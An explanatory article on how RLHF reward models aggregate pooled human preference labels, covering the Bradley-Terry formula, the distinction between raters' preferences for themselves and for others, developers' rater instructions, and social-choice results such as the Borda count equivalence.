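# Preferences About Other People in Reward Models Trained on Pooled Human Labels

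## What are pooled preference labels and other-regarding preferences?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

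Raters (also called annotators or labellers) choose between two answers. A rater's choice may express a wish about which answer they would like to get themselves, or about which answer other people ought to get, since the finished system will answer them too. The training data records both wishes in the same form, as a mark beside one of the two answers. Developers then merge the marks of many raters into one dataset, without regard to who made them, to produce a set of pooled labels.

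### From a choice to a score

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. At that stage it tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. RLHF comes afterwards, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters compare possible outputs. The developer then combines the judgments where several raters have looked at the same output, trains a reward model on the result, and uses that reward model to adjust the language model.

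In each comparison, a rater sees a prompt (a message a user might send) and two answers to it, and says which answer is better. Some interfaces also ask how much better. Early work on Claude used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that developers still reduced such ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model on them. He adds that the winning answer need not be good, only better than the alternative shown.

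The merged training set is a long list of triples, each containing a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't include the raters' names, circumstances or reasons. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe the reward model as trained on the aggregate preferences of many crowdworkers. Coyne notes that when several raters have judged the same pair of answers, a developer can pass on either the majority's choice or the percentage of raters who chose each answer. The percentages show whether raters disagreed, but not why.

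The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns its internal representation of a prompt and one answer into a single score for that answer. In the last step, the AI system generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this step because training produces too many answers for people to judge.

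Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known, omit the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. They still use the same kind of data, and Coyne extends almost all of his analysis of raters to them.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the combined strength:

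P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Reward models use an equivalent version. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, so that the score can be any number, positive or negative. Then

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words: the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores should split raters evenly. An answer one point ahead should win about 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead about 88%.

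The prediction depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100, so a reward of 101 means nothing without the scores of the competing answers.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices. For each triple, the reward model scores both answers, and the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty across the dataset, which amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

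The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy reflections of it. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well, and for many comparisons it plainly is. If nine raters in ten prefer the clearer of two explanations of photosynthesis, treating the tenth as noise does little harm. But the formula has no separate term for a rater who wants something different from the others, or who is answering a different question. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all go into the single number for strength, as do the rater's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison.

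### How much pooled human labels still matter

This kind of training data can now also come from comparisons made by a language model, a practice known as AI feedback. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default, in large part because of its price. He estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model generates feedback using a list of written principles.

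Leading developers still collect human choices. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. According to the same document, the model's later training aimed to make it behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but doesn't state what share of it came from people. It also names synthetic data from other models and feedback that users send with a thumbs button. Google's (2026) training summary for Gemini is more specific about the source, listing "human-preference data" in the later stages of training.

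None of these documents gives proportions. Lambert reports that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but that the leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage. So pooled human labels are still one of several sources of training data for leading models, but outsiders cannot measure their share.

### Preferences about oneself and about other people

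A self-regarding preference is about what happens to oneself. For example, someone might pick the shorter of two answers because they like brief replies. An other-regarding preference is about what happens to other people. It may be kind or hostile, or it may concern fairness, as when a person wants strangers to be treated equally.

Whether a preference is self-regarding or other-regarding depends on what it is about, not on who loses out if it is satisfied. A man who wants his neighbour's music turned off so that he can sleep has a self-regarding preference, even though the neighbour would lose the music. Earplugs would satisfy him. If he wants it off because he thinks nobody should listen to songs like that, his preference is other-regarding, and earplugs would not satisfy him.

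His second reason is a nosy preference. The term comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook, contrasts nosy preferences with private ones, in which a person cares only about their own allocation or experience. In the chapter, "nosy" covers any concern with outcomes that affect others, so it is as broad as "other-regarding". It is more useful to define a nosy preference narrowly, as an other-regarding preference about what another person may have, see or do. For example, wanting a stranger not to read a certain book is nosy, while hoping that the stranger recovers from an illness is other-regarding but not nosy.

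Calling a preference "nosy" is not a criticism of it. The chapter's examples include not wanting other people to see bomb-building instructions and not wanting other people's personal data disclosed. Few people would want a reward model that ignored either preference. According to the chapter, most classical social choice theory assumes private preferences, but nosy ones are everywhere in content moderation and AI training.

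A single person can hold both kinds of preference within one ranking. The chapter retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a character called Prude considers who should read a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let another character, Lewd, read it. Prude's first choice may come from distaste for the book, but only a concern with Lewd's reading explains the second.

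A second-order preference is a preference about a preference, either one's own or someone else's. These two senses are easy to confuse. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has a self-regarding second-order preference. A father who wishes his son wanted to study has an other-regarding one, and so does a woman who wants her friend to get whatever the friend wants.

Lambert and colleagues mention both senses in one sentence. They write that a minority of economists consider preferences prohibitively difficult to measure because people have preferences over their own preferences and over each other's. They trace this idea to a 1984 essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, and add that the RLHF process does not reflect this view.

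### A question about gambling

Suppose a user asks an AI system where they can gamble legally. Answer A gives directions, and answer B declines to help. One hundred raters, who fall into four groups, compare the two answers. The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Group | Raters | Choice | What they want | Kind of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-users | 30 | A | Directions for themselves | Self-regarding |
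| Quitters | 10 | B | A refusal for themselves, because they are trying to stop | Self-regarding, and second-order about their own wish to gamble |
| Objectors | 45 | B | That nobody gets help to gamble | Other-regarding and nosy |
| Deferrers | 15 | A | That other adults get what they ask for | Other-regarding, and second-order about other people's wishes |

Own-users gamble, or would like to, and choose the answer they would find useful. Quitters also judge the answers by what they would want to receive. They have some desire for the directions, but they choose the refusal because they would rather not satisfy that desire.

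Objectors and deferrers, who make up 60 of the 100 raters, never gamble, so neither answer would be useful to them. All 60 are expressing a preference about other people. Such preferences can be permissive as well as restrictive. Deferrers care about strangers as much as objectors do, and that concern leads them to choose the directions.

The two groups differ in whether the user's own wishes affect which response they choose. Suppose the user had added that they were trying to give up gambling and wanted to be turned away whenever they asked. Deferrers would have switched to B, because they want the user to get whatever the user wants. Objectors would have chosen B either way, because they have a first-order preference that people not get help with gambling, whether or not those people want to gamble. An objector who also wished that nobody felt the urge to gamble would have a second-order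 preference too, about other people's desires, but it would be quite unlike the deferrers' preference.

Real raters would be harder to classify. A man who gambles now and then might want directions for himself but a refusal for his brother, and his choice could depend on how his instructions were worded. Whatever his reasons, the data would record only which answer he chose. The 100 raters in the example produce 45 triples in which A is the chosen answer and 55 in which B is, so a reward model fitted to them would score B, the refusal, slightly higher.

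## What do raters report when they choose between two answers?

In the gambling example, the raters decided for themselves what they were judging. Own-users considered which answer they would like to receive, while objectors considered which answer anybody ought to receive. A developer can settle this in advance by telling raters what to look for, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual request as "which output is better", typically with little further guidance.

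"Better" could mean better for the rater, for the person asking or for society. Imagine a rater who bets on football most weekends. The table shows how she might choose between directions to a legal gambling venue (A) and a refusal (B), depending on how she understands the request.

| Question she has in mind | Choice | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer would I want? | A | She would use the directions |
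| Which answer would most people want? | B | She thinks most of her neighbours disapprove of gambling |
| Which answer is better for the person asking? | B | She suspects that anyone who has to ask is new to gambling and could get into debt |
| Which answer would the company want? | B | She assumes the company is afraid of bad publicity |
| What should society allow? | A | Gambling is legal, and she thinks adults should be free to find it |

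Her opinions are the same in every row. Her choice expresses a self-regarding preference if she considers what she would want, and an other-regarding one if she considers the person asking or society. If she guesses what most people or the company would want, she is predicting a preference she may not share. Her guess can still bring other people's nosy preferences into the data, as when she doesn't mind gambling herself but picks the refusal because she thinks her neighbours would prefer it.

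Even if raters agreed on the question, they could still choose for different reasons. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One rater cares most about medical accuracy, another about sending the user to a doctor, and a third about keeping the user calm. All three want what is good for the user, but they can prefer different replies.

### Welfare preferences and all-things-considered preferences

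In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that discussions of combining preferences often go wrong because people use the word "preference" for different things. They define a welfare preference as a preference over outcomes that affect one's own welfare, leaving out any concern for the welfare of others. An all-things-considered preference is about overall goodness, including social and moral considerations. An elicited preference is any preference that a developer collects while applying an alignment technique, so it may be a welfare preference, an all-things-considered preference or something else.

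Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine developers asking users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most users saying yes. Counting every answer equally seems to work if the aim is to increase users' immediate welfare. It works badly for finding out whether the model ought to generate the stories, because the developers asked only about enjoyment. A user could say yes and still think that copying the stories would wrong their authors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto over the majority's wishes.

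An overall judgment can include a rater's other-regarding preferences, but it doesn't separate them from her self-regarding ones. The user who weighs her enjoyment of the stories against the authors' interests is an example. If she decides against the model, her concern for the authors outweighed her enjoyment, but if she decides in favour of it, her answer looks the same as that of someone who never thought about the authors.

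Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that most RLHF labels are preferences in the everyday sense. Raters usually judge how well an answer meets some standard, such as following the user's instructions, and the paper calls this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. A judge at a dog show can give a poodle first prize without wanting to own one, and a rater can recognize a good answer to a question they would never ask. On this view the labels are data about a standard, and the paper proposes that AI systems follow standards that the people affected have negotiated.

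This is convincing for a request such as "summarize this article in three sentences", where raters can check the answer against the instruction, but less convincing for harmfulness. Raters have no agreed test of whether directions to a casino are harmful, so they have to supply much of the standard themselves. If a rater believes that nobody should gamble, that belief will probably affect what he counts as harm. Even if he sincerely thinks he is applying a standard, his label will still depend on his preference about how other people live.

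### Why a developer might follow a rater's choice

Coyne distinguishes three reasons why a rater's choice might matter to a developer. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or hold some authority over how the system behaves. The same label from an objector means something different in each case.

On the extension model, raters decide cases that the designers have no time to decide, and should choose as the designers would. An objector who picks the refusal because he disapproves of gambling has made a mistake, unless the designers also want the system to refuse. If they do, his label is correct, but only because his preference about other people happens to match theirs. Designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. They can label some answers themselves, compare the raters' labels with their own, and remove raters who differ too often.

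On the evidence model, the designers treat a rater's choice as a reason to change their own minds. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. The objector's label is only as good as his knowledge of gambling when it is used as evidence that gambling directions harm people, and a debt counsellor's label would deserve more attention. If his label is used as evidence of what the community thinks, it is one response in an opinion poll. His expertise doesn't matter for that purpose, but the developer needs a representative sample and needs to keep the percentages on each side.

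On the authority model, raters have a say because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Only a random or representative group has this standing, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. One of Coyne's sample questions for this model is "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" This is a direct request for an other-regarding preference, so an objector who says yes and a deferrer who says no have both done what the developer asked. The own-user's label looks out of place, since legislators are supposed to think about more than their own convenience.

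These roles are hard to combine. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with its designers cannot also claim that the remaining raters speak independently for the public. Coyne allows that designers may themselves want to follow community standards. A rater who extends the designers' judgment would then have to report what the community thinks, even if neither the rater nor the designers agree.

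Vague instructions lead to what Coyne calls fragmentation, in which some raters try to follow the designers' wishes, others try to apply an independent standard, and others make the decision themselves. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. A developer who pools such labels is combining guesses about company policy, opinions about harm, and raters' own decisions about what strangers may read.

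### What developers have told raters to do

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's main example of the extension model. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Yet the instructions told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks a rater could not tell from this whether to judge harm by company policy, community standards or their own view.

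In its 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic said its policy was mostly to let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than for agreement about which answers were helpful or harmless. Coyne classes this as the evidence model, because Anthropic hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

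An answer is helpful to the user, and harmful to the user or somebody else, so both words refer to effects on people other than the rater. The instructions therefore didn't ask raters which answer they would like to receive. An objector could mark the gambling directions as harmful, and a deferrer could mark the refusal as unhelpful, without either of them misunderstanding the instructions.

A more recent project asked explicitly about a system's behaviour towards everyone. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected public input from over 1,000 people on its models' defaults, meaning how they behave when nobody has told them to do otherwise. Participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts from a hypothetical user and ranked four possible answers to each. They then rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this),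 and could add their own. The released data include both a personal ranking and a ranking for the world.

Many of the criteria are preferences about what a stranger should be told. In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Criteria with positive ratings included warning him about the legal risks and stating a clear moral objection. Helping him as long as the advice stayed within the law had a negative rating. These are nosy preferences in the narrow sense. Another prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its positively rated criteria included pointing out the drawbacks for women and leaving out moral commentary unless the user asked for it, the second of which is close to the deferrers' position.

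OpenAI did not treat the results as binding. It compared them with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, then adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. In Coyne's terms, the participants were more like witnesses than legislators, although the questions were like those one might ask a legislature.

Researchers at Meta took nearly the opposite approach with Community Alignment, a public dataset of comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and not to consider what "the company or others might value". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions.

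This instruction rules out guesses about what the company or most people want, but not a rater's own views about what other people should get, so it doesn't limit raters to self-regarding preferences. The instructions also asked for rankings that fit the rater's "personal preferences, values, and interests". An objector's conviction that nobody should have help with gambling is his own opinion, so he could follow the instructions exactly and choose the refusal for everyone.

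Who wrote the prompt may matter more than the wording of the instructions. Community Alignment raters first compared answers to prompts that the researchers had prepared. Later they wrote their own, and were encouraged to raise something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. Raters who write the prompt are the users, while those given a prepared prompt have to imagine a user, who may be a stranger or themselves in another mood. Self-regarding preferences should therefore play a larger part when raters write their own prompts, though the instructions don't guarantee it. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to judge answers to prompts that weren't their own, and they acknowledge that participants might have used other criteria for their own prompts.

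### What Community Alignment found

That survey came before the dataset and covered nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as requests for travel tips or personal advice, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers selected three of the answers to differ in the values they expressed, and the fourth was a language model's default reply.

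Most of the answer sets varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious beliefs to secular, rational ones. The other runs from what they call survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

People within each country differed widely. Most had average scores near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. Country made little difference on these everyday prompts. The 21 language models the researchers tested were far more alike. Their English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of participants' scores.

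This limits what raters can report, because developers usually get the answers for comparison from language models. When the researchers had models generate four answers independently, only 15% of the sets on average contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. When they asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues compare the usual situation to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. The person will choose one, but the choice won't reveal what they wanted.

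The researchers then trained models to favour each kind of value. With independently generated answers, the trained models usually did little better than the originals. With deliberately varied answers, they often beat the originals in 70% or more of comparisons, although the gains for secular values were smaller. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so this experiment tested the effect of the range of answers, not the choices of human raters.

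Raters can express a preference about other people's behavior only when the two answers differ in a way that bears on it. If both answers give a user directions to a casino, one politely and one curtly, a rater who objects to other people gambling can only express a view about manners. His objection enters the data only if one of the answers is a refusal.

The researchers used the more varied method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten raters judged the same set of answers. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's early dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt, and that 28 of those raters made most of the comparisons. Community Alignment also records which choices came from the same rater and includes written explanations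 for 44% of comparisons.

All this makes Community Alignment much better evidence of how far people differ, but it does not separate what raters want for themselves from what they want for others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one. A rater who picks the religious reply might want to hear it when she is grieving herself, or might think that a grieving stranger should hear it.

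### Judging for oneself and judging for others

Research on content moderation shows the difference more clearly because researchers ask people about themselves and about others separately. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed that people think media messages influence others more than themselves, an idea known as the third-person effect. Researchers have often found that people who expect a large influence on others are more willing to support censorship.

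Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control*, tested this with a nationally representative survey of 984 US adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content on social media. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that seeing such posts had a powerful influence on their own attitudes and behaviour, and then on other people's.

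| Type of content | Influence on self | Influence on others | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3.89 | 5.28 | 0.81 |
| Violent content | 3.77 | 5.19 | 0.81 |
| Sexually explicit content | 3.55 | 4.99 | 0.82 |

The average gap between the two ratings was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants. This ratio, called Cohen's d, is large by the usual conventions in psychology.

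Participants also chose whether platforms should remove each type of content for everyone or let each user set how much of it to see. Like the earplugs in the example of the neighbour's music, the personal setting lets people avoid what they dislike without affecting anyone else. Only a small majority chose it for hate speech (52.4%), violent content (52%) and sexually explicit content (55.3%). The others wanted removal for everyone, although a personal setting could have kept the posts out of their own feeds.

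The more influence people thought the content had on others, the more likely they were to want it removed for everyone. Each additional point on the seven-point scale of perceived influence went with odds of choosing the personal setting that were 26% lower for hate speech, 25% lower for violent content and 14% lower for sexually explicit content. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived influence went with increases of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.39 standard deviations, respectively, in support for a platform-wide ban.

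By contrast, people with high support for free speech had about 2 to 2.7 times the odds of choosing the personal setting. They may have been as concerned with other people as the deferrers were.

These results fit the idea that many people support bans for other people's sake, but they don't prove it. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot establish cause. The regressions did not include perceived influence on oneself, and some people may think that such posts strongly affect everyone. People may also want a ban for their own sake. A member of a minority group may fear what readers of hate speech will do to him, and filtering his own feed would not protect him. Participants also did not compare AI answers, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate how many RLHF labels are other-regarding.

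The gap between the two ratings also raises doubt about how well people judge on behalf of others. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that the public overestimates the influence of such content on other people. Their survey cannot confirm this, because it didn't measure actual influence, but the two averages are hard to reconcile in a representative sample of Americans. If participants accurately rated the influence of hate speech on themselves at 3.89, their estimate of 5.28 for other people was too high. If that estimate was accurate, they underestimated the influence on themselves. A rater who thinks about strangers when choosing between two answers may make the same error. He might trust himself with directions to a casino but choose the refusal because he thinks other people would lose control, even though many of them also trust themselves and doubt others.

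## How does pooling turn many people's labels into one score?

In the gambling example, 45 of the 100 raters chose directions to a legal venue (answer A) and 55 chose a refusal (answer B). A reward model trained on these 100 labels has to fit them all with one score for each answer.

### The gambling example in numbers

Let d be A's score minus B's. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(d), so the total training penalty is

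−45 log σ(d) − 55 log σ(−d)

The penalty is smallest when σ(d) = 0.45, which means that the predicted share of choices for A equals the actual share. Solving for d gives

d = ln(45/55) ≈ −0.20

The refusal therefore scores 0.20 higher than the directions. The same calculation for parts of the group gives very different answers.

| Raters | Choose A | Choose B | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
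| All 100 | 45 | 55 | −0.20 |
| Own-users and quitters | 30 | 10 | ln 3 ≈ +1.10 |
| Objectors and deferrers | 15 | 45 | −ln 3 ≈ −1.10 |

The 40 raters with a personal stake favour the directions by three to one, while the 60 who never gamble favour the refusal by the same margin. Pooling gives every label the same weight, so the refusal scores higher because the larger group prefers it.

The next stage of training can magnify a gap of 0.20 so much that a narrow majority of raters produces a system that nearly always refuses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an ideal version of that stage. The system's odds of giving A rather than B equal its odds before training multiplied by e^(βd), where d is A's score minus B's and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the system gave each answer half the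 time before training, it would afterwards give the directions 45% of the time with β at 1, about 12% with β at 10, and less than 2% with β at 20.

### Direction without strength

Now suppose that we give each rater a number for how strongly they feel, positive if they favour A and negative if they favour B, and that these numbers can be compared between people.

| Group | Raters | Strength for each rater | Total for the group |
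|---|---|---|---|
| Own-users | 30 | +4 | +120 |
| Quitters | 10 | −4 | −40 |
| Objectors | 45 | −1 | −45 |
| Deferrers | 15 | +1 | +15 |
| All | 100 | | +50 |

The total strength of people's preferences favours giving the directions by 50 points, but more of the labels favour refusing. Each label records which response a person prefers, not how strongly, so one person who mildly disapproves of giving the directions cancels out one who badly wants them for their own use.

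These figures are made up, and the result depends on them. If each objector's strength were −2.2 instead of −1, the labels would still be 45 to 55, but the total would be −4 and the refusal would win on strength as well. The total also gives full weight to objectors' and deferrers' feelings about other people's lives, and many philosophers would dispute that it should.

When raters are inconsistent, their pooled labels carry a little information about the strength of their preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) assumes that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and averages the raters' probabilities to get the pooled one. On that assumption, an own-user with a strength of 4 would pick A about 98% of the time, while an objector with a strength of 1 would pick B only about 73% of the time. Averaged over all 100 raters,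 A would win about 53% of comparisons and get the higher score.

This is an advantage of pooling only if people with weak feelings choose almost at random. But someone can care only a little about gambling and still be quite sure which answer he disapproves of. Even where the assumption holds, making a strong feeling stronger soon has little effect on the labels. Doubling each own-user's strength to 8 would add 120 points to the total but add only about half a label in every 100.

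### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) developed a general theory of pooling. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, facts that only the rater can see, random errors of judgment, and the standard the rater is applying, which differs between labels when a developer merges helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels. In the gambling example, the hidden context is the rater's group. The question a rater has in mind when the instructions are vague is also hidden context.

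In their model, a rater's utility for an answer a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and utility is how good the rater thinks the answer is. A rater picks whichever answer has the higher utility. The reward model never receives z, so all it can learn about two answers a and b is p(a, b), the share of raters who choose a over b.

Their first theorem is that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen answer from the same set. Comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie.

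The proof has three steps.

1. At the best fit, a small change in any answer's score leaves the total penalty unchanged, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to each score is zero.
2. For answer a, that derivative is proportional to the sum of σ(r_a − r_c) − p(a, c) over all answers c. Here σ(r_a − r_c) is the predicted win rate of a against c, and p(a, c) is the actual one. If the sum is zero, then a's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count.
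3. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, and so a higher average. The answers' scores must therefore come in the same order as their Borda counts.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit. The core of the result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on paired comparisons in the 1920s.

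With two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three or more it may not be. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which gives the same directions as A but curtly. All 100 raters prefer A to C, since even objectors would rather people were polite. Raters split between directions and a refusal as before, whether the directions are polite or curt.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
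|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (polite directions) | – | 45 | 100 | 72.5 |
| B (refusal) | 55 | – | 55 | 55 |
| C (curt directions) | 0 | 45 | – | 22.5 |

If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are about 0.53 for A, 0 for B and −0.99 for C. The polite directions now score higher than the refusal, and the reward model predicts that 63% of raters would choose them over it, although only 45% do. The raters' views on gambling have not changed, but the extra score that the polite directions gained from a comparison about manners also counts when they are compared with the refusal.

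Sometimes no set of scores comes close to the labels. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. To fit the labels, each answer would have to score ln 2 more than the next one around the circle, which is impossible. All three answers have the same Borda count, so they get equal scores, and the reward model predicts an even split in each comparison, although the raters split two to one.

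### When the scores match average utility

Many people would want the scores to rank answers by average utility across raters, because that accounts for how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which this happens. A rater's deviation on an answer is their utility for it minus its average utility across all raters. If the deviations for different answers are independent and have the same distribution, and the difference between two of them is at least sometimes close to zero, Borda count and average utility rank the answers in the same order.

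The condition fits well with ordinary errors of judgment, such as those raters make when they compare two explanations of photosynthesis. Random errors are as likely to favour one answer as the other, so pooling enough labels cancels them out.

The gambling example violates the condition. Averaged over all 100 raters, A is better than B by 0.5. Subtracting this average from each group's strength leaves deviations of +3.5 for own-users, −4.5 for quitters, −1.5 for objectors and +0.5 for deferrers. The condition requires equally large deviations towards A and B to be equally common, but 45 raters deviate by 1.5 towards B and none deviate by 1.5 towards A.

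Preferences about other people tend to cause this kind of failure because they depend on the content of an answer. An objector dislikes every answer that helps people gamble and likes every refusal, so his deviations for different answers are linked. The spread of deviations also varies between answers. For example, objectors, own-users and deferrers might give similar ratings to a general history of card games but disagree sharply about an answer that gives a casino's address.

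Self-regarding preferences can break the condition too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and, judging only for themselves, would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. They lose a little when the information appears, while poorer students lose a lot when it doesn't, but the assistant learns from the majority's labels to leave it out. Other-regarding preferences add a further difficulty because they bring in votes from people who will never receive the answer.

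The reward model can fail to score the answer with the highest average utility highest even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. In another of their examples, answer a gives 60% of raters a utility of 10 and the rest 0. Answer b gives 90% of raters 3 and the rest 1, and answer c gives everyone 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of raters prefer a to each of the others. Yet b has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of raters prefer it to c. The reward model would therefore score b highest, although its average utility is less than half that of a.

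A better fitting method could avoid some of these errors, but no method can avoid all of them. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to every rater, while answer b is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the other half. On average b is worth 1, so it is the better answer. Now suppose instead that b is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half. Its average is −1, so it is the worse answer. Half the raters choose b in both cases, so the labels are the same. Any method that always gives the same output for the same labels must rank a and b the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

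Halpern and colleagues point out that noise in the raters' choices doesn't solve the problem unless the probability of a choice is directly proportional to the difference in utility. They also report a result by Gölz and co-authors on how much utility the Borda winner can lose. The result assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness η. The larger η is, the more likely raters are to choose the answer they prefer. In the worst case, the ratio of the best answer's average utility to the Borda winner's grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². So the guarantee weakens as raters become more consistent. This fits the gambling example, where the objectors outvoted the own-users when their choices were perfectly consistent but not when they were inconsistent.

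These results don't imply that pooling usually gets average utility wrong. The condition on deviations is sufficient but not necessary, and the refusal would be the better answer on average if people's strengths of feeling were different. But a developer cannot tell from the labels alone which case applies.

### Ranks and the incentive to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the difference between the two rules in another way. Average utility adds up the raters' utilities as they stand. Borda count first replaces each utility with its percentile among all the answers, as that rater sees them, and then takes the average:

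Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

where F_z turns a utility into a percentile for raters with hidden context z. If a rater's utilities follow roughly a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Improving an answer from average to good raises its percentile a lot. Improving it from excellent to life-changing barely raises it.

With just two answers, the preferred one is always at the 75th percentile and the other at the 25th, counting each answer's tie with itself. An own-user with a strength of 4, a deferrer with a strength of 1, and a fanatical objector with a strength of 1,000 therefore all contribute the same amount. Unlike a simple average, this compression protects users from a few raters with extreme views about how others should live. It also hides how much the answer matters to a small group with great need, such as students who depend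 on a Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that the compression can be good or bad depending on the setting.

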